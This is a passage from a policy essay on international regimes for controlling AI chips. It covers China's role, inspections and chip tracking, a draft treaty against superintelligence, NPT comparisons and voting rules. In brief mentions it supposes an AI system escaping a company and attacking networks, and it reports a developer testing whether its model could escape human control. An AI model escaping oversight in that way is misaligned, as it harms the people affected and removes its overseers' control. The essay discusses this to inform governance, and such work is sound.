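But those results are poor evidence for the second premise, because Chinese developers used foreign chips to achieve them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be 1.5 million chips at about one kilowatt each, the figure for Nvidia's older H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China. It cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as the H100.

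Huawei also seems unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI, a research group, expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power in a year as Nvidia, and its individual chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch's forecast is much closer to Rhodium's weak case than to its strong one.

There are also signs that large models can run, and perhaps train, on Chinese chips. Cunningham reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can train a very large model, though not necessarily one close to the best.

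The second premise is therefore too strong. Without foreign chips, China would probably fall behind but still be able to reach a dangerous level of AI capability within a few years of the leaders. Whether that delay is enough depends on how quickly safety research advances, which nobody can forecast well.

### What China could take from membership

Opponents of Chinese membership expect Beijing to take the benefits of a regime and evade its duties. A veto would be especially useful to a member that wanted looser limits. Algorithms keep improving, so a cap on the computing power for a single training run would have to fall to stay equally strict, and China could block each reduction.

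Negotiators could reverse this advantage by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty and requiring agreement to stop them. A veto would then keep the stricter rule in place. If the schedule turned out to be wrong, correcting it would need both Chinese and American consent.

A more awkward problem is that inspectors in a leading American data centre may learn how the developer connects its chips, what it is training and where its security is weak. Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

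Some methods reveal less than others. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a finished model produces, but not the much larger streams of data chips exchange during a big training run. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code. A developer might also have to repeat a sample of its declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, though Scher and Thiergart say one would be hard to build.

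China would presumably also demand relief from export controls. A government cannot recall chips once it has exported them, so China could join, stock up and leave. Rented computing power carries less risk, because the owner can cut it off. An agreement could begin with rented access, as in Rhodium's transactional scenario, and allow chip sales only after inspections had worked for some time. But the risk of being cut off makes renting less attractive to Beijing, which wants to end its dependence on American hardware.

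China would have its own doubts about American compliance. Washington has changed its chip rules so often that Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether a promise of relief would hold.

### What verification would require of members

Inspections are the usual answer to such mutual distrust, as in the US-Soviet treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: checking what known data centres do, making sure that new chips go only to known data centres, and finding hidden chips.

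New chips are the easiest to track. Inspectors would record each one at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to its data centre. The narrow supply chain makes this feasible, but the United States and China cannot verify an agreement on their own, because inspectors would need access to plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at TSMC, and Beijing might not trust figures from a government it does not recognise. An outside body might do the counting, if both governments would let it in.

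Inspectors would also have to enter Chinese factories, including those of SMIC. The other countries could gain that access if China were a member, but not through a supplier group aimed at China. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, though they expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

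The more physical access a host country gives inspectors to its known data centres, the less it has to wait for new monitoring technology. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of research.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most useful to a treaty are the least mature. A meter built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which means between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began now. By then the concentrated supply chain that tracking depends on may no longer exist. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari argues that the standard should be equipment that reveals tampering, as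 in nuclear inspections, rather than equipment that is tamper-proof.

The hardest part is finding hidden chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records help, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China but not to particular companies. The other 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

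Recent smuggling makes it harder to get an honest initial count of China's chips. A Chinese company that bought Nvidia chips through a false customer has good reason not to declare them, since the declaration would be evidence against its suppliers. The regime might therefore have to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date. American prosecutors would dislike such an amnesty, but without it the first inventory would omit the chips that inspectors most need to find.

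### The proposed agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have published a full draft treaty with China as a co-founder. It aims to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. They think reaching that point could take decades. They believe no developer is on course to control such a system, and that failure to control it could mean human extinction.

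The United States and China would have to start the agreement. They would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it, because between them they have most of the leading AI developers and enough influence to bring in other countries. The council could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small even as the wider coalition grows, because a treaty is easier to change when few parties have to agree. Most members would therefore accept rules that two governments had written.

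The draft's main limits cap the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

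To enforce the limits, members would locate existing chips, track new ones and move all large groups of them into monitored facilities. A large group means more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number looks very small, but a simple calculation explains it. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If it averages 40% of that during training, hidden chips would reach the treaty's thresholds in roughly these times:

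| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Sixteen chips would be obsolete before they could exceed the upper limit, but a hidden data centre just small enough to escape the satellites could exceed it in three days. The agreement therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers, electricity records, spies and short-notice inspections, all of which the draft includes. If inspectors are not satisfied about a group of chips, the owner has to switch them off and let inspectors check that they stay off.

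Limits on hardware would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with fewer calculations, so the draft also bans some research on AI algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Many scientists would find this more intrusive than any limit on chips, and the ban would be harder to verify because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

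Non-members would face much harsher treatment than they do under existing export control regimes. Members would withhold AI chips and the equipment and materials for making them. They could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, "if needed", disrupt a non-member's attempt to build superintelligence. States that joined would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger. They propose a series of stages because no government is ready to sign the whole text today.

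The draft is thus a mutual-restraint regime for its members and a supplier group against everyone else. It avoids the contradiction of applying both approaches to China, because China would be one of the two countries in charge. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback. They also concede that the agreement would give up useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

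How the limit is set determines which country gives up more. A freeze at present levels would keep China behind, so it would have little reason to sign. The United States would be the reluctant one under a common ceiling below what both countries have already done, like the one in this draft, because it would erode the American lead. Each government would have to think the danger greater than its loss. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, but neither government has publicly accepted a figure like that.

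### Whether to tighten or to offer first

Even people who want China to eventually join a regime disagree about what to do before then. Some would tighten controls first, either to gain time or to have something to bargain with. Others would offer to ease controls in exchange for an agreement.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has argued for tighter export controls for some time. "The strategic window for export controls is now—not later," it wrote in an earlier submission, arguing that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain a decisive advantage. Rhodium Group traces the urgency to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If AI systems could do this without human help, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Jensen Huang, who was running Nvidia again by early December, regards self-improvement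 as another normal step in AI development and would rather keep China buying American hardware.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since linked the controls to restraint at home. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, including whether developers will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He proposed principles for legislation and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he would support a complete pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

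Rhodium applies this reasoning to chips. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk them only if China slows down too, and controls are a way to slow China without its consent. On this view, a lead gives the United States time to be cautious. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of six to nine months.

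The plan, which makes China a target now and perhaps a member later, is coherent but has two weaknesses. The controls work only if American developers spend the time they gain on safety, and no law yet requires them to. China is also likely to see restrictions on its chips, followed by an offer to freeze, as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Anthropic's argument is not wrong just because it competes with Chinese developers, but that competition will make Beijing harder to persuade.

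Rhodium's figures give some support to bargaining with China early. If China's domestic chip production is weak, access to American computing power would multiply its total computing power in 2030 by 3.4 (17/5). If production is strong, access would multiply that total by only 1.7 (5/3). Relief from controls is therefore worth about twice as much to China, in proportion, while its own industry struggles. But Beijing may prefer to wait if it expects to overcome its difficulties soon, and it can answer tighter controls with restrictions on minerals.

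Washington now licenses sales of the H200 to China, the one recent offer of relief from its chip export controls. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to Chinese firms trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This suggests that offering second-best hardware would no longer win many concessions from Beijing. However, the offer did not test whether China would accept limits in exchange for relief, because the United States asked for a share of Nvidia's revenue and not for any restraint on Chinese AI.

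One compromise is for both sides to take small steps at the same time. China might admit inspectors to a few data centres while the United States let those data centres rent a fixed amount of computing power. Neither would have to trust the other with much, and each could see whether inspections worked before going further. A refusal would also become clear early, before the United States had given up any controls it could not restore.

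### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have so far not publicly discussed caps or inspections. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By September, the chips that Washington had licensed for China had still not shipped.

When Xi visited Washington that month, he urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. The summit still produced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and which was due to meet again by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for contacting each other about a serious AI incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*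 (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they left unclear what would count as an incident and what they would have to tell each other. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

An incident channel is useful even between states that agree on nothing else. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American networks, a call from Beijing might stop Washington from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But the channel does not limit what either side builds or let either side check what the other reports.

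After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that the Chinese readout had one line on AI, saying that the two countries should improve communication, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent went further, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions".

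The accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's contains anything like a rule, and inspectors could not verify it by counting chips. Thorbecke calls it the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington, then, still treats China as a target while also holding talks with it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs on the agenda.

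### What China proposes instead

China rejects being treated as a target and has proposed institutions of its own. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, supports an international institution within the United Nations framework, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Beijing had opposed exclusive groups for three years when Chinese officials attacked closed circles after the San Francisco Declaration.

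These proposals would make China a founder, but not of a control regime. They favour open membership and wider access to technology, and neither would cap computing power or send inspectors to chip factories. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing has also been courting other countries with open-source AI. A state that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips may find open-source AI more attractive than an American licence. The proposals would do little for a government that wants hard limits, although China could still first discuss such limits in an open organisation.

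China's domestic policy suggests more concern about the danger than its diplomacy does. In September 2026 it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Chinese companies have been slower. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. But Tencent recently released an 81-page report that included outside evaluations of the most serious risks, and DeepSeek commissioned a third party to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

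None of this commits China to an international limit, and Thorbecke notes that some officials still dismiss talk of existential danger as American fearmongering. She also points out that the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate AI that threatens its own control. The planned law could help a future control regime if it required developers to report large training runs to the state, because Beijing would then at least know what it was agreeing to limit.

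## States without a chip industry

Most of the United Nations' 193 members make no advanced AI chips and host few of them. A supplier group could work without these countries today, since they sell nothing that could replace what its members withhold. One argument for admitting them anyway is that, for the regime to be legitimate, those bound by its rules or endangered by AI should have a say. The other is that their membership would make the regime more effective, because a country with no chip industry today may later supply, host or shelter what the regime restricts.

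The two arguments favour different states. One gives Barbados a claim to a say even if it never hosts a large data centre, while the other is a reason to recruit a country with cheap electricity and weak laws, whether or not it is owed a say.

### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument is that countries should have a say in rules and dangers that affect them, and a chip regime involves both. It would decide what companies in Kenya or Peru may buy and affect how well the world guards against AI accidents that could reach those countries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, notes in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that a few places develop the models but "the risk can travel anywhere". He cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents,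 while low-income countries have six.

Sellers can object that a supplier group binds only its own members, because a government that stops its companies from selling chips to Peru has not made law for Peru. This objection is fair when the buyer can get comparable chips elsewhere, but nobody else sells chips as good as Nvidia's. It is weaker still if members sell only to countries that pass certain laws, because the group is then shaping the laws of countries outside it.

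Another objection is that the principle would admit too many states, since AI affects nearly everyone, and that one vote per state would give Barbados, with under 300,000 people, the same weight as India. The principle supports giving every affected state some say, but it doesn't establish a right to an equal vote, let alone a veto. Advance notice, a right to be heard or a shared regional seat could satisfy it.

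Speed is also a reason not to give every state a vote. If the danger is close, people in Barbados might be safer if six governments wrote the rules quickly than if 193 wrote them slowly. That depends on the six caring about harm to Barbados, and they are more likely to overlook it if no Barbadian is present when they write the rules.

### Effectiveness

The premises of the effectiveness argument are that countries with no chip industry may one day be able to undermine a control and that they are easiest to recruit early. A country with no chip factory gives up little by promising not to export chips.

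New suppliers of finished chips will be rare, because a leading fab takes many years and tens of billions of dollars to build. New suppliers of parts can emerge more easily, even in countries without the industry that uses them. In October 2003, Western authorities stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. A factory in Malaysia, which had no nuclear industry, had made them for the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and the shipment had passed through Dubai. Malaysia belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time but did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

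Countries can become hosts for data centres much faster, as Malaysia has shown. To become a refuge, a country needs only a government willing to let developers do what other countries forbid. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares such a "compute haven" to a tax haven.

Producers can keep a haven from getting chips by refusing to sell to it, but this works only while they control the supply and a dangerous project needs a great many chips. Neither condition is likely to last. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed each year, a project that takes 10,000 today would take about 310 in five years (10,000 / 2⁵). Far more countries could hide 310 chips than 10,000, and some might buy them from China. The effectiveness argument is therefore fairly weak now and gets stronger with time.

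Even if every country joined the regime, some havens would remain, because a government without trained inspectors cannot enforce what it has promised. States can also be bound by export control rules without joining a regime. After the Khan affair, the fifteen-member UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. The same method could work for AI chips if neither the United States nor China used its veto, but it would address only the effectiveness argument for universal membership, not the legitimacy argument.

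### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the usual model for a regime that nearly every state joins. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties. It recognises only five countries as nuclear powers, those that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a state without nuclear weapons.

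| Article | Promise | Made by | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Not to build or acquire nuclear weapons | States without them | Most have complied; Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes, and North Korea built a bomb |
| III | To accept inspections, and to export nuclear material only under safeguards | States without them accept inspections; all parties control exports | Inspections widespread, and stricter since the 1990s |
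| IV | To share peaceful nuclear technology | All parties, especially suppliers | Reactors and training for many, but suppliers restrict enrichment technology |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | All parties, especially the five | About 12,000 warheads left, down from some 70,000 in 1986 |

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, though American security guarantees to allies such as Japan and West Germany probably account for part of the difference.

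Many states without nuclear weapons complain that they kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the five nuclear powers it recognizes did not. They are partly right. The United States and Russia dismantled tens of thousands of warheads, but no treaty has limited their forces since New START expired in February 2026, and China is building more. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

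The NPT's review conferences work by consensus and have become a poor place to settle the complaint. The latest one deadlocked over Iran in May 2026, and those of 2015 and 2022 deadlocked over other regional disputes (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. The treaty's duties stay in force when a conference fails, but that would help less with chips because their limits need frequent revision.

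Countries without the technology would give up more under a chip treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nearly all of them want computing power, while most never wanted a bomb. They would therefore have more reason to insist on an equivalent of Article VI, requiring chip-rich countries to limit their most dangerous projects.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed applying the nuclear model to chips. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards and check whether countries met them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would copy Article III of the NPT by barring members from exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

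To comply with the agreement, a government would probably have to know about large training runs on its territory before they began, make developers protect their models from theft, and have independent experts test the resulting models. Belfield proposes reaching the agreement in four phases.

In the first phase, every leading AI chip gets a unique identity, and a registry tracks it from the factory to the data centre to destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.

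The second phase adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is accountable, so sellers have a reason to check their customers. Inspectors audit holders at random. Suppose the registry lists a million chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips picked at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If smugglers have taken only 1,000, the chance falls to 26%. Random audits are likely to detect diversion on the scale that a large training run needs, but much less likely to detect small thefts.

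In the third phase, members require security features on the chips themselves. One feature checks a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the answer. A chip moved from Europe to China would answer some 80 milliseconds late, since signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and would have to travel an extra 8,000 kilometres each way. Belfield expects a delay of only a few microseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near the server. Other features could make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives a signed permit, or let a training run begin only when several parties have approved it.

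Permits would matter a great deal to countries without a chip industry. If the United States alone issued them, it could switch off a data centre in Nairobi that Kenya had already paid for. Belfield's idea of requiring approval from several parties could protect Kenya if importing countries were among them, though each additional party could also block work that the others thought safe.

Only the fourth phase affects outsiders as a group. In that phase, members stop selling the best chips in quantity to countries that do not take part in the agency, and resume sales to any that comes into compliance. The first three phases mostly tighten existing export controls, so the producing countries could complete them without ever offering other countries a way to join.

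Belfield thinks the active participation of five producers would be enough: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use product that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect most electronics. He concedes that critics may call the arrangement arrogant and unfair, as they do the NPT, and that it gives countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. In 2024 he expected supply to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future. That looks less certain now that Chinese lithography machines are in factory trials.

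### For whom chips are an inducement

Access to chips gives countries that want very large data centres but cannot make the hardware a strong incentive to join. The incentive would remain after they joined, because chips age quickly and they would need new ones. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the conditions. The Emirates have since obtained a promise of chips directly from Washington. A state that can get such a deal has little reason to accept an international agency's inspections, so the agreement would work only if the producers gave up side deals.

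The threat matters little to most poor countries. They lack the electricity and money for a large data centre, and an agreement that restricts only large quantities would not affect their small purchases. They can also rent computing power abroad. The inducement to join is therefore weakest for the states that universal membership would add, and those states would want something else in return for joining.

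Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November asked governments, companies and charities to set up shared regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a pool of 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, plus buildings and power. This is cheap for the producers. A pool would also be easy to inspect because its chips would be in one known place, and the host could lose access to new chips if any disappeared.

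### A registry begun by the producers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a registry, but to support a "pause button" that could halt AI training above a set amount of computing power. Every factory that makes qualifying chips would report how many it produced, their specifications and who bought them. Inspectors would check these reports, sometimes without warning, against factory logs, customs papers and the purchases of large cloud companies.

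The registry would warn national governments of suspicious patterns, and they would decide whether to refuse a licence. Governments that do not want to hand over their licensing powers might find the registry easier to join than Belfield's agreement, under which an agency's finding would trigger a ban.

The main chip producers would still write the most important definition, because a working group of technical agencies, the EU's trade department, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would decide which chips count as high-performance. Countries that only buy chips appear later, when regional groups help with inspections and states with weak regulators receive money or technical support. That division makes sense for measuring a chip's performance, but it is harder to defend for the export rules that Al Ramiah and colleagues would build on the same data, because those rules would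 classify buyers and set quotas for them. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries in a similar way and offended many of them.

China makes advanced AI chips but is not in the working group. Without reports from Chinese factories, the registry would omit a growing share of the world's chips, and the Chinese government is unlikely to report to a body whose thresholds it did not help set.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

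Belfield's agreement and the registry both start with a few producers and let others join later. India's experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows how that can go wrong. Its founders created the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The group's later rule requiring full-scope safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its military plants to inspectors.

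In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, began to seek an exception for it from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export guidelines. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors, follow the guidelines in its own exports and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. On 6 September 2008 the group, which then had 45 members, granted the waiver by consensus. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until the last days, then agreed under heavy American pressure. The waiver let India buy reactors and uranium but gave it no vote on the guidelines it had promised to follow.

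India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied within days. China insisted that members must belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India could join the treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons, because it had tested its first bomb seven years after the cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. The group's procedures list NPT membership as a factor to consider, not a requirement, but the group decides by consensus, so China's objection was enough to block India, which is still not a member.

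India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. China belongs to none of these three export control regimes. This suggests that India's rivalry with China did more to keep it out of the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, than its export record did. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because several other members of that group also worried about rewarding a country that had stayed outside the NPT.

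Consensus thus lets any existing member block a later applicant, whatever the applicant has done to qualify. A new member can also use its veto against a rival, as India could have done to Pakistan if it had joined first. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chair of the group, tried to prevent this with a draft under which a new member from outside the NPT would promise not to block another such applicant, but the members did not adopt it.

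A chip regime could easily repeat the pattern. South Korea or Japan, for example, could use its veto as leverage against an applicant in a dispute unrelated to chips. Pax Silica admitted India within weeks of inviting it, but that coalition imposes no binding duties.

### What outsiders have asked for

Governments outside the producer group have mostly asked for influence over AI models and help using them, and seldom for a vote on chip exports. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, South Africa and India as well as China, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. The following month the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member.

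The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with the technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. By that count, earlier talks had left out many countries, though attending a two-day meeting gives a country little influence.

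In September, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Leaders of 20 countries signed at its launch, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. Of the six main producers of chips and chipmaking machines, only the Netherlands and Germany were among the first signatories. By 20 November, 32 states supported the call, according to Global Issues.

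A smaller group signed the Paris declaration of 9 November. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed alongside seven richer countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and nine AI companies, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration covers testing models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and does not mention chips.

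Guterres made the broadest request on 23 November, at the close of the Barbados summit. He asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, common approaches to testing, and help for countries that cannot carry it out alone. He has also argued that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Gill had said on 20 November that the framework would be a non-binding basis for national rules, not a treaty or regulation.

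Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the summit, went further and wanted foreign companies to give buyers, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" that could cut off their AI models in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron said that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. Both ideas use the leverage that countries without a chip industry have because AI companies want their customers. Barbados is too small to use this leverage alone, but a large group of buyers might be able to.

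The UN's main obstacle is the United States. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. It planned to send a senior diplomat to Barbados, but it has not endorsed a binding UN role. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to try to meet the one-year deadline.

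### Starting small or starting universal

A regime that starts small can act while the producers still control the supply. It can also test its registry and inspections before asking 190 governments to rely on them. But its founders may then prefer to keep membership small, because they will have written rules that suit them and each new member would dilute their influence. Countries left waiting may buy Chinese chips or join a Chinese-led organisation, and either would weaken the controls.

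A regime open to all states from the start avoids insulting some of them with second-tier membership and gives every government some reason to defend the rules. But it risks spending years negotiating a text weak enough for everyone to sign, while the producing countries lose control of the supply. The UN framework has given up binding force even before negotiations begin. The terms can also be unequal even when membership is equal, as many states without nuclear weapons believe they are under the NPT.

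The NPT took a middle course. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a committee of 18 nations in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons then demanded more in return for forgoing them, and the superpowers added the disarmament promise of Article VI the following January. The treaty took effect once its three depositary governments, Washington, London and Moscow, and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China joined only in 1992. Any state can join by depositing a document, and no member can veto its entry.

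A chip regime could start small and still be open to any country that meets published conditions. The producers would launch the registry and the controls, and at the same time publish what a country must do to join: pass certain laws, report its chips and admit inspectors. An independent body would check whether an applicant had met these conditions, and no single member could block an applicant that qualified. Open entry suits a mutual-restraint regime better than a supplier group, which has to keep its target out. The founders would have to give up their veto at the start, while they still need other countries' cooperation, because they will have much less reason to do so once their controls work without outsiders.

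## Who would set the rules

Meeting a regime's entry conditions does not determine how much say a country has in its rules. India follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines without a vote on them, and Taiwan has promised in a trade agreement to align its controls with American rules that it cannot amend. Even a full member can have little influence if the main decisions are made elsewhere.

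### Four ways to decide

All four existing export control regimes make decisions by consensus, so any member can block a change. This slows decisions, but a government that has agreed to a control has less excuse for enforcing it badly.

With majority voting, a proposal passes once enough members support it, and members that voted against it still have to comply. Votes need not be equal. At the International Monetary Fund, they depend mainly on the size of each member's economy. The most important decisions there need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5%, so it can block them on its own. A chip regime could weight votes by each country's share of the equipment market, which would give most of the votes to the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

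A core group can also write rules that others follow. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. One reason is that banks are wary of countries the group publicly lists as falling short of them.

Finally, one state can apply its own law abroad without other governments' agreement, as the United States does with the foreign direct product rule.

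Majority voting is awkward for a supplier group because an outvoted producer can still sell its product. Suppose five of the six main producers vote to stop selling immersion machines to China and the Netherlands votes against. Only the Dutch government can refuse ASML a Dutch export licence, so it has a practical veto over these machines under any voting rule. The others could safely outvote the Netherlands on high-bandwidth memory, which no Dutch company makes. Majority voting therefore works best for products that the losing side could not supply, unless another member can use its own law to restrict the losing side's companies.

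### How much a veto costs

If each of n members independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, it passes under a consensus rule with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is about 43% for Wassenaar's 42 members and 89% for a group of six. With 35 or more members, a proposal is more likely to fail than pass.

Voting rules matter more when objections are common. If each of six members objects to a fifth of all proposals, only 26% pass by consensus. If five votes are enough, 66% pass, and if four are enough, 90% do.

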